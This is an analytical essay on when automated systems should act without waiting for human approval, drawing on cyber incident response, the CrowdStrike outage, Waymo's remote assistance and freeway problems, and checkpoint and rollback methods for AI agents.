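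Kimball proposes talks on automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and a move away from prompt retaliation. A firebreak could still block a launch after communications failed, because it would not need a human order. But it could not authorise retaliation, so a country that relied on one would need successors and radio links that could survive an attack. Otherwise an enemy would have reason to destroy them first, and the country's own commanders would have reason to ask for authority in advance.

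## Cyber defence against attacks faster than human approval

Companies and government agencies already have to decide how much authority to give in advance, because intruders can take over a computer network before anyone approves a response. Security firms measure this speed as breakout time, the time from an intruder's first foothold to reaching another machine or gaining more powerful access. The security company CrowdStrike put the 2025 average for criminal groups at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds, according to *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) by the researcher known as MalwareTech, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017.

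Approval often takes much longer. An analyst checks the alert and declares an incident, and then other departments discuss what to disconnect. MalwareTech says the whole process can take days. Software that checks alerts in a millisecond would not help much if the discussion still took half an hour.

AI agents now carry out parts of these attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous incidents" involving what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The victims include federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) reports that one such framework, ARTEX, has been linked to recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board. An FBI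 official said that attackers using ARTEX had gone from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, but the bureau did not say how common that was.

The three hours include the time needed to break in, which the 29-minute breakout time leaves out. Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot be the only cause. MalwareTech wrote in September 2026 that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare. CISA's findings have since made that claim out of date, although they do not show that AI attacks are faster than the best human ones. The greater advantage of AI attacks may be that one group can attack many more organisations at once.

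### What CISA advises

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert dated 30 November 2026, deals with advance authority in one sentence, which recommends that organisations designate authorised users to perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Most of the alert covers ordinary precautions, such as installing security updates promptly and dividing networks into separate parts.

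CISA leaves nearly all the details to each organisation:

| Question | CISA's answer |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | Users whom the organisation designates |
| What may they do? | Containment actions, which CISA does not list |
| Within what limits? | Someone must have approved and tested the action beforehand |
| Must they be able to restore service? | The alert does not mention backups or recovery |

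The alert is advice, so organisations can ignore it. It also includes no condition for ending the authority, whereas even Eisenhower's predelegation lapsed once a commander could reach the president.

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes CISA's recommendation as "advance authorization", which is fair as long as readers understand that the authority goes to people. CISA does not recommend letting AI systems act before a person decides. An engineer with permission to disconnect a server no longer needs a manager's approval at the time, but still has to look at the alert.

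The FBI's 90-day Countershift campaign, also launched on 30 November, covers some of what CISA leaves out. It advises organisations to decide in advance who can act in an emergency. Mboizi (2026), in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, reports that this includes who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. The FBI also warns that an attack can disable the systems needed for recovery, and asks organisations to plan how they will keep essential services running.

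Two of the campaign's recommendations are hard to combine. *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) summarises them as telling defenders to act "at machine speed" but to require a person's approval for important decisions by AI tools. Nobody can consider an important decision in 27 seconds. An organisation could satisfy both recommendations by having a person approve a rule months in advance. Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons leave the same loophole.

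In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Louis Eichenbaum of the security vendor ColorTokens points out that small organisations such as rural hospitals and water utilities may not even have anyone watching alerts overnight. Authorising an engineer to contain attacks doesn't help if that engineer is asleep when one happens. Eichenbaum and Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, both want the government to fund regional teams of responders and round-the-clock monitoring that small operators could share. These services would give small operators a human fallback authority and remove one of the best reasons for letting software act alone.

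### Why defenders cannot use agents as attackers do

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the main argument against copying the attackers in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives a detailed account of it.

Chismon begins by arguing that an attacker's agent can tell whether it has succeeded more easily than a defender's can. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and AI tools do well on tasks with such clear results. If a defender's agent blocks an address and nothing further happens, it may have stopped the intruder, the intruder may have found another route, or there may never have been an intruder.

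Mistakes also do much more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again. Defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad security patch can take down the remote-access network and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from operating. In the threshold model, an attacker's *F* is close to zero, so the attacker can let an agent try almost anything, while a defender's *F* may be as large as the harm from an attack. Chismon writes that some company boards would see little difference between harm caused by a defender's mistake and harm caused by an attack.

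He concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. The premises support this conclusion for actions that could cause serious disruption, but less well for those that are easy to reverse. His framework allows for this difference, because the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He suggests starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise intelligence for human analysts. He says that organisations should not rely on agentic defence for now, and that the problem of making autonomous action safe enough is still unsolved.

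The NCSC is nevertheless building such a defence. In July 2026 it announced Cyber Shield, which The Record describes as a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency's reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, was that AI had cut some of an attacker's preparations from weeks to minutes. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would work much faster than people, within parameters set by system owners, government bodies or regulators. This is compatible with Chismon's warning if the NCSC solves the safety problem before it deploys the agents widely, but the fear of being too slow that motivates the project could also persuade officials to deploy them before then.

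### Which defensive actions can be undone

Reversibility is easy to misjudge, because someone may be able to cancel a command in a second when its effects will last for days.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine from the network | Reconnect it | Delays and lost work |
| Revoke a credential, such as a password or access key | Restore it or issue a new one | Stopped services, if many programs share the key |
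| Block traffic | Delete the rule | Lost business, or a locked-out engineer |
| Change a live industrial system | Reverse the setting | Damaged equipment or an interrupted supply |
| Strike back at the attacker | Usually impossible | Damage to other people's computers, and legal liability |

Isolating a machine is the easiest response to reverse, provided someone can still reach the machine. Locking one employee's account is almost as easy to reverse, but revoking a key built into software may stop dozens of services. MalwareTech says organisations often leave stolen credentials active to avoid that disruption, and intruders then use them to return.

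A defensive action can be reversible in principle but cut off the usual means of reversing it. For example, an engineer can quickly delete a rule that blocks traffic, unless the rule also blocks the remote connection needed to delete it. Someone then has to travel to the equipment.

In industrial systems, an attack or the response to it can also have physical consequences. Restarting a water pump is simple, but low pressure while it was off may have let contaminated water into the pipes. Thomas describes someone at a small utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. An AI agent would need the same knowledge of the plant, and a mistake might harm people who have nothing to do with the network.

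The case for withholding advance permission is clearest for counterattacks. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so an automatic counterattack could hit another victim, perhaps a hospital. US Justice Department guidance warns businesses not to "hack back", and the National Law Review (2025) explains that doing so could expose them to criminal charges or civil damages. Counterattacks are also rarely urgent, because they do not retrieve stolen files and a defender who has contained the intrusion can leave the attacker to the police.

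### An isolated hospital server

Suppose a hospital's security software detects a possible intruder on the server that holds medication records. The software can isolate the server immediately or wait for a human. The figures here are invented. Each minute without the server costs the hospital $500 in delayed treatment and extra work. If the alarm is false, an engineer needs 20 minutes to confirm this and 10 more to restore service, so the mistake costs $15,000.

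We assume that if the alarm is real, an intruder will encrypt the records for ransom before a human approves a response, but that isolating the server immediately would stop the attack. A hospital with no working backup needs ten days to rebuild, at a cost of $7.2 million. One with tested offline backups needs a day, at a cost of $720,000. Isolation is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 0.2 percent for the hospital without backups, or above 2 percent for the hospital with them. If an alarm has a 1 percent chance of being real, the first hospital should therefore isolate the server and the second should wait.

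Ransomware groups commonly copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it. Suppose the theft would cost the hospital and its patients another $1 million, a loss that backups would not reduce.

| Hospital's position | Cost of a false alarm | Loss from waiting if the attack is real | Isolate if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tested backups | $15,000 | $8,200,000 | 0.18% |
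| Tested offline backups | $15,000 | $1,720,000 | 0.86% |
| Tested backups and manual operation | $3,000 | $1,144,000 | 0.26% |
| Tested backups, but nobody to reconnect the server for six hours | $185,000 | $1,720,000 | 9.7% |

Once theft is included, even the hospital with backups should isolate the server on a 1 percent alarm. Backups still reduce the expected loss from waiting after that alarm from $82,000 to $17,200, but they no longer change the decision. The ability to rebuild gives a defender much more reason to wait when an attacker might destroy data than when an attacker might disclose it, because backups cannot make stolen patient records private again.

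A good manual fallback can encourage fast automatic action, even though it also makes waiting less dangerous. In the third row, staff who have practised with paper records reduce the cost of an outage from $500 to $100 a minute, both in a real attack and in a false alarm. If destruction were the only danger, these two reductions would cancel out and the threshold would stay at 2 percent. But the cost of theft does not fall, so the hospital should now be more willing to disconnect the server.

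The last row shows how much the time needed to restore service matters. If a false alarm at 2 a.m. leaves the server offline for six hours until someone can spend ten minutes reconnecting it, the hospital should require much stronger evidence before letting software isolate the server. But a hospital with nobody on duty to reconnect the server is also the least able to stop a real attack by hand. Shared overnight monitoring would help with both problems.

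In these figures, every minute of an outage counts as equally harmful, but staff may manage on paper for an hour and struggle badly by the second day. A patient who receives the wrong drug cannot be adequately compensated. The backups must also work. Attackers look for connected backups and destroy them, so at least one copy should be offline. A hospital that has never practised a full restoration does not know whether it will take one day or ten. The FBI's advice to make sure systems are safe before bringing them back is also important, because a backup made after the break-in may let the intruder return.

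### The CrowdStrike failure

The hospital example assumes that software isolates one server at a time. But on 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The company had automatically sent the update to give its customers new information about how to detect attacks. There was no intruder, and no AI agent made the decision.

CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe other programs but an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC the company released a small file to help detect a technique intruders were using. The file made the software look for a 21st value when it had received only 20, and Windows crashed. Each time an affected machine restarted, it loaded the same file and usually crashed again.

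CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. But machines that kept crashing could rarely stay online long enough to receive the correction. Some recovered after repeated restarts. For many others, a person had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, often after entering a long key to unlock the disk. Some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 25 July, six days later.

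CrowdStrike could replace the bad file with a good one in minutes, but this method of undoing the mistake relied on the machines that the mistake had disabled. Going by the replacement time alone, its engineers might have put the model's *r*, the share of the harm they could undo, close to one. The fallback that survived was people on site with the right keys, so the speed of recovery depended on how many of them could reach the machines, and how quickly.

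CrowdStrike had also let customers delay new versions of its main software, so that others would discover any faults first. This setting did not cover the detection files, so customers who used it received the faulty file as quickly as everyone else.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike added checks for this kind of error and began releasing detection files in stages, starting with small groups of machines. It also gave customers control over when and where to install them. Microsoft required the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, and began work on letting their products run outside the kernel. In 2025 it introduced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a Windows machine that cannot start download a repair from a separate recovery system. The download does not depend on the damaged part of the machine, though it still needs an internet connection.

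If a new attack is spreading within minutes, gradual release leaves the last customers exposed while the first group tests the update. CrowdStrike's original approach made sense if slow protection was the main danger, but it gave too little weight to the harm from sending the same error everywhere. Imperial College London's *The UK Cyber Growth Action Plan Brochure* warns that poorly tested patches can have "global consequences" even without an attacker. An AI agent with authority over thousands of customers' machines would create the same danger, because a single misjudgement could isolate all of them at once. Hospitals' paper records and spare engineers would not be enough if every server went offline together.

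### The case for autonomous defence

Supporters of autonomous defence argue that people are already the slowest part of the system. Roy Katmor, chief executive of Orchid Security, which sells products for controlling access to company systems, told Zurier that enterprises could not counter autonomous attacks "by simply hiring more people". He wants government funding for defensive automation and standards for automated containment. *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a TechRadar opinion piece, argues that defenders must respond with agents of their own.

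Katmor has a commercial interest in the answer, but the argument does not depend on that interest. If an intruder can move in 27 seconds, no human approval will arrive in time, however many engineers a company hires. It is less clear that the response has to come from an AI agent. The TechRadar article mainly describes agents that find and fix weaknesses before an attack. This work is valuable, and it is much less dangerous because people can usually review and test a repair before installing it.

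Other vendors disagree with Katmor. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told Zurier that companies "cannot layer defensive AI onto a broken foundation". He recommends limiting what each account can do and removing permanent administrator rights. Keeper sells tools for managing passwords and privileged accounts, so his advice too is close to his own business. However, CISA gives similar advice about permissions in its alert.

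MalwareTech objects that AI agents are a poor choice for rapid defence because they are slower than ordinary software and sometimes unreliable. But he strongly supports automatic action. Some alerts, such as those for a program copying passwords from memory, are rarely false. He wants ordinary security software to respond to them by immediately isolating the machine and locking the account, which most such products can already do. He argues that someone can reconnect the machine later but can't undo a ransomware attack.

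This is the reasoning behind the "undo only" row of the threshold model, and MalwareTech gives no sign that better recovery would make him want to wait. Much of Chismon's objection doesn't apply to his proposal, because a fixed rule that isolates one machine has limited reach and predictable results. The proposal would be much riskier if the same rule could isolate every machine at once, or one that controls a water pump.

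The defender would rather stop the attack from spreading. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps passwords in a protected area that an intruder cannot read even after taking over much of the machine. Dividing the network into sections keeps one infected laptop from reaching every server. Like hidden submarines, these measures reduce what the defender loses by taking time to decide. Unlike backups, they can also protect against theft by keeping the intruder away from the data.

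## Driverless cars that stop and ask a human

A driverless car that waits usually only delays the drivers behind it, whereas a network defender who waits gives the intruder time to work. Robotaxi companies have based their fallback authority on this difference. A car that is unsure can ask a person for help. If it cannot continue at all, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that leaves as little danger as the circumstances allow. It usually does this by pulling over to the side of the road, but if it can't reach the side, it may have to stop in its lane.

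Waymo, which provides more than half a million driverless trips a week, described its remote assistance in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Nobody watches the cars continuously. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of staff, and someone trained for that kind of question answers, on average within seconds. The car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

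Waymo's staff can confirm that it is safe to proceed or suggest a path around an obstacle. They cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and the car can reject their advice. The one exception is a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour, which Waymo says it has used only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

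The car's ability to refuse a remote worker's guidance is an imperfect safeguard. The same report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, people deferred to a machine that was wrong.

If a Waymo car loses its connection to remote staff, the company says it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If the connection works but all the staff are busy, the car waits for an answer, possibly at the entrance to an intersection.

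### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) later told the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble. They treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

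At some signals, however, the cars asked staff to confirm that they could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked in smaller outages. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

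The 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, which some accounts misreport as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the figure does not show how often a car failed at a dark signal. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. For most of the rest, Waymo had to send its own crews or tow trucks. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 such retrievals.

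A second human fallback failed at the same time. Waymo has a phone line for police, firefighters and ambulance crews who need a car moved. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called it 31 times during the outage and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that started the outage.

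Waymo attributes the stalls to the backlog of requests. That is probably the main reason, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have had trouble reaching staff at all.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support his view, since the cars could evidently handle dark signals. But the rule for when a car should ask for help is also part of its software, and Waymo later changed that rule.

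### When every car asks at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. One person for about every 43 cars can be enough because cars normally run into difficulty at different times, but a blackout causes difficulty for hundreds of them at once.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 600 cars share ten remote staff and each request takes one minute to answer. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once every two hours. That makes five requests a minute, so half the staff are idle and every car gets its answer in about a minute.

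When the power fails, each car reaches a dark signal every ten minutes and asks for confirmation at one in four of these signals, or once every 40 minutes of driving. The fleet now sends 15 requests a minute, three times as many as before, but the staff can still answer only ten. The queue grows until 200 cars, a third of the fleet, are blocking the streets while they wait, each for 20 minutes. It then stops growing because the cars still moving send only ten requests a minute.

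| Situation | Requests a minute, if no car is waiting | Staff | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 5 | 10 | About 1 minute |
| Blackout | 15 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 15 | 20 | About 1 minute |
| Blackout, cars ask half as often | 7.5 | 10 | About 1 minute |

The options in the last two rows solve the problem equally well for the cars but differ in cost. Ten more people would need wages all year, and on most nights they would have nothing to do. Software that makes cars ask less often costs very little to run once engineers have written and tested it. A company looking only at the queue will therefore tend to choose more autonomy.

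The threshold model treated *s*, the share of the loss that the fallback prevents, as fixed. But when many cars share the same human staff, *s* is high if one car asks for help and very low if hundreds ask at once. The overload is therefore an argument for letting the cars decide for themselves.

The company also doesn't bear the whole loss. When a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, part of the loss falls on the patient, who is not Waymo's customer. If Waymo counts only its own costs, it will probably hire too few people to answer questions from its cars and calls from emergency services.

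### What Waymo changed

Waymo's remedy gave the cars more freedom to proceed without confirmation. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information about the dark signals there. Its filing to the commission says this reduces the volume of requests to staff, and its public account said the update would let cars cross "more decisively". If the cars send fewer requests for the same number of dark signals, they cross more of them on their own judgment. This is predelegation, because the extra freedom depends on a condition that Waymo defined in advance. It is also preemptive autonomy, because Waymo introduced it after its staff had proved too slow.

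There is a good case for the change. A blank signal on an ordinary day may be a working light that the car's cameras cannot see properly. Information that the whole district has lost power makes it much more likely that the signal is dead, and a person looking at the same picture may have little to add. According to KQED, Waymo said the 7,000 crossings passed without incident. Waymo also says that software improvements had already been reducing requests per mile, so the blackout may only have brought forward a change that would have happened anyway.

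Waymo also strengthened its human fallback, but has been less specific about how. An alert now warns the company when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. He also would not commit to connecting the cars to the fire department's notices of areas to avoid.

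A state law has since required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. This should help a firefighter blocked by a car. But the law does not limit how long a car may wait for an answer, so a company could comply and still have a long queue of cars.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argued after the outage that regulators need rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Regulators would have little data to work from, since all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Without that figure, a city can't estimate how many cars would stop in an earthquake, or for how long.

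### The freeway suspension of November 2026

In San Francisco, the cars asked for more help than the staff could give. On freeways, the main problem was that the cars didn't recognise a situation where they needed help.

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Similar incidents followed in California on 18 May. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide that month and resumed them in late July with updated software, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

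Despite the fixes, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

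A federal recall notice describes Waymo's cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. It lists at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce them, but within days three more cars had entered lanes closed off with cones. On 19 November the company filed two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The second concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

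More remote staff would probably not have prevented these incidents. Waymo's staff answer the cars' questions but don't monitor for problems, and a car that hasn't recognised a closed lane won't ask about it. A fallback that the machine has to request protects only in situations the machine registers as uncertain. This limit is more serious than the queue, because a company can fix the queue by hiring more staff.

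Waymo gave its cars more freedom after their waiting caused trouble during the blackout, but the DMV restricted them after their own decisions caused trouble. Before Waymo can resume driverless freeway trips in California, it must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In the meantime, it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can step in without waiting for the car to request help.

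The cars may still be safer than human drivers overall. Waymo's own comparison, which Potter cites, finds 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than with human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. A reduction of that size would outweigh a good deal of blocked traffic. The company says the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

But the comparison covers only crashes, so it leaves out a car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes or drives among road workers without hitting anybody. A fleet can also have an excellent average and still behave badly in the rare events that affect all its cars at once. The overall figure is also weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo began freeway trips in Los Angeles only in November 2025 and suspended them for part of 2026, so city streets probably account for most of the miles.

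### Where stopping is a safe default

Stopping works on a city street because traffic is slow and other drivers can usually see the car and go around it. The car loses a few minutes, and the choice is easy to reverse. But one car in the wrong place can still do harm. The day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Stopping also becomes less safe as more cars do it, because ten stationary cars may block the whole street.

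Freeway traffic at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres every second, so a driver who comes upon a stationary car has very little time to react. Waymo's 2-mile-per-hour tool exists because a car stopped in a freeway lane is not safe. Continuing can be just as dangerous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that could make a Waymo car on a faster road slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. A car on a freeway therefore needs to be able to reach the shoulder or an exit on its own, even when it cannot interpret the situation and nobody is answering.

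An aircraft can't stop in midair. If its systems fail or it loses contact, someone or something must keep flying it until it lands, so its designers can't make waiting for a human the default unless the human is already on board.

Stopping also fails for a defender under attack, in this case because it does not stop the attacker. The closest equivalent to pulling over is disconnecting the affected machine, the kind of action CISA wants organisations to authorise in advance.

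## How checkpoints and rollback work for AI agents

An AI agent that works on computer files can often go back to the point before it acted, unlike a driverless car that has blocked an ambulance. A checkpoint is a saved state to which the system can later return. Rollback means returning to a checkpoint and undoing, as far as possible, what the agent has done since. If an effect cannot be erased, someone can offset it with a compensating action, such as refunding a payment.

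Companies are more willing to let an agent act alone when its actions are easy to undo, so a company that overestimates what it can undo will give its agents too much freedom.

### What a checkpoint has to save

An agent's work is spread over at least three places. The first is files and databases. The second is the memory of running programs, such as a test server the agent has started, which holds data that no file contains. The third is the agent's context, the text the model reads at each step, including its instructions, earlier decisions and tool results. These have to match after a rollback. If someone restores only the files, the context will describe edits that no longer exist, and restoring only the context leaves edits in the files that the agent has no record of making.

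Files are the easiest part to restore, because programmers already use tools such as Git to keep every version of their code. But these tools don't save the memory of running programs, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out, so the agent has to restart after a restore. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, keeps that memory. Two existing virtual-machine systems took 0.84 and 1.07 seconds to save a checkpoint and about half a second to restore one. A system that copied only files took 14.2 seconds to restore, mostly because it had to restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions. The agent has to wait while the system saves a checkpoint, so a one-second save at each of 300 steps adds five minutes to the task.

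Another solution is to save only when nothing important is running. In *TenonAgent* (2026), each action runs as a new program that must finish before the system saves, and anything a later step needs must be in designated folders. If the agent has started a background server that later steps rely on, the system does not shut down the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent works.

A checkpoint records the state of the system but not what the agent did outside it, which requires an action log. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records every model call and tool use. Each record contains the request, the reply, any error, and the file versions before and after. When the agent returns to a checkpoint, the system reads the earlier replies from the log instead of rerunning those steps, so an email the agent sent before the checkpoint does not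 go out twice.

Even a complete log can be misleading, because a web request may succeed just before the connection fails, leaving an error in the log. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that this error does not prove that nothing happened. Someone has to check with the service that received the request.

### Three kinds of rollback

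The simplest kind of rollback restores an agent's internal state. The context is only text, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes. Long-term memory is harder to roll back because an agent that keeps notes for months may have copied a false fact into several summaries, and correcting the original note doesn't correct the summaries.

Workflow rollback undoes a partly finished task. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel when it finds that no hire car is available. Since 1987, database engineers have had a method for this called a saga, which divides a long task into small steps and pairs each with a compensating step that undoes it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, so here it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for AI agents. SagaLLM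 has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the task, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate "Undo Agent" to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a model that may make things up, including details the compensating steps need.

The third kind tries to undo effects in the outside world, such as a payment, a message or a deletion in another company's system. The agent's own checkpoints can't do this. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 agent tools by how hard their effects are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest class, mainly for tools that only read information. Of the other 203, 115 went in the highest class, which includes any message delivered to outsiders, and only 31 in the class for effects that can be undone exactly. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148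 of them with an AI model's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse.

Research on all three kinds of rollback is scarce. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it took. The 27 include all three kinds of rollback, and the authors think work on external effects is rarer still.

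The survey is not exhaustive, but it probably does not understate the amount of research on rollback by much, because most of its searches targeted neglected subjects such as rollback and deletion. But researchers have published several recovery systems since the survey's date of June 2026.

### An invoice with an extra zero

Suppose a building firm's AI agent receives a supplier's bill for $1,800 and reads it as $18,000. At 10:00 it enters the wrong figure in the project's cost file and in the firm's database. It then emails the customer, who pays for materials, that they will cost $18,000. After that, it pays the supplier $18,000. The firm's bookkeeper notices the mistake at 11:00.

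According to Waghmare and Sufi, something can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of its earlier state, whoever restores it can already do so without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

The cost file meets all three if only the agent has touched it. But if a colleague added a delivery charge at 10:40, restoring the 10:00 copy would erase that charge along with the agent's mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, restoring the whole file always lost later edits. A three-way merge did better. It compares the file before the agent's edit, after that edit and as it is now, so it can remove the agent's change and keep a colleague's work in another paragraph. When the two edits overlapped, the software left the conflict for someone else to resolve.

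The database row is also easy to correct if the log contains the old value and nobody has changed the row since. But at 10:20 the firm's purchasing agent read the wrong figure, calculated that the project was over budget and cancelled a timber order. Correcting the row does not reinstate the order, so the firm has to order the timber again, perhaps at a higher price.

For the email, the firm can only send a correction. The customer has already read the first message and may have called another builder. If the email had included another client's confidential prices, no correction could make them secret again.

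The supplier can refund the extra $16,200, but the firm needs the supplier's cooperation and has to manage without the money until it arrives. The refund is a second transaction and does not erase the first. If the supplier goes bankrupt before paying, the firm may lose most of the money.

| Action | What the firm can restore | What it can only compensate | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
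| Edit the cost file | The old figure | Nothing, if only the agent edited it | A colleague's later work, if the restore overwrites it |
| Change the database row | The old amount | The cancelled timber order | Delay or a higher price |
| Email the customer | Nothing | A correction and an apology | What the customer has learned or done |
| Pay the invoice | Nothing | A refund | Lost use of the money, or an unpaid refund |

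Now suppose the firm holds outgoing emails and payments in a queue until the bookkeeper reviews them. At 11:00 both are still waiting, so the bookkeeper deletes them, corrects the file and the row, and reorders the timber. The customer never sees the wrong price, and the supplier doesn't receive the wrong amount. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) calls this "withholding" and contrasts it with compensation, which is needed once an effect has left the system.

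The queue works only if the reviewer finds the mistake. A bookkeeper who compares the payment with the database will see $18,000 in both and may approve it, so the bookkeeper has to check the payment against the supplier's bill. The queue also didn't protect the timber order, because the purchasing agent read the database directly. If other software acts on an internal record, changes to that record may need review too.

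Reviewing every payment can cost more than it saves. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong, each mistake costs the firm $2,000 even after any refund, and reviewers catch three-quarters of them. Review then saves an average of $3 per payment. If it costs $5 in staff time, the firm should let routine payments through and hold only the larger ones, where mistakes cost more. The firm can also let the agent edit files freely, so it still gets much of the benefit of autonomy. But a review queue is no use for urgent actions, such as disconnecting a server from an intruder who may move within seconds.

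### Whether rewinding helps agents finish their work

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks that they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task had between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checked in a fixed order. The agent never saw the full checklist. After each submission, it learned only about the first requirement it had failed. The run ended after five consecutive failures on the same requirement.

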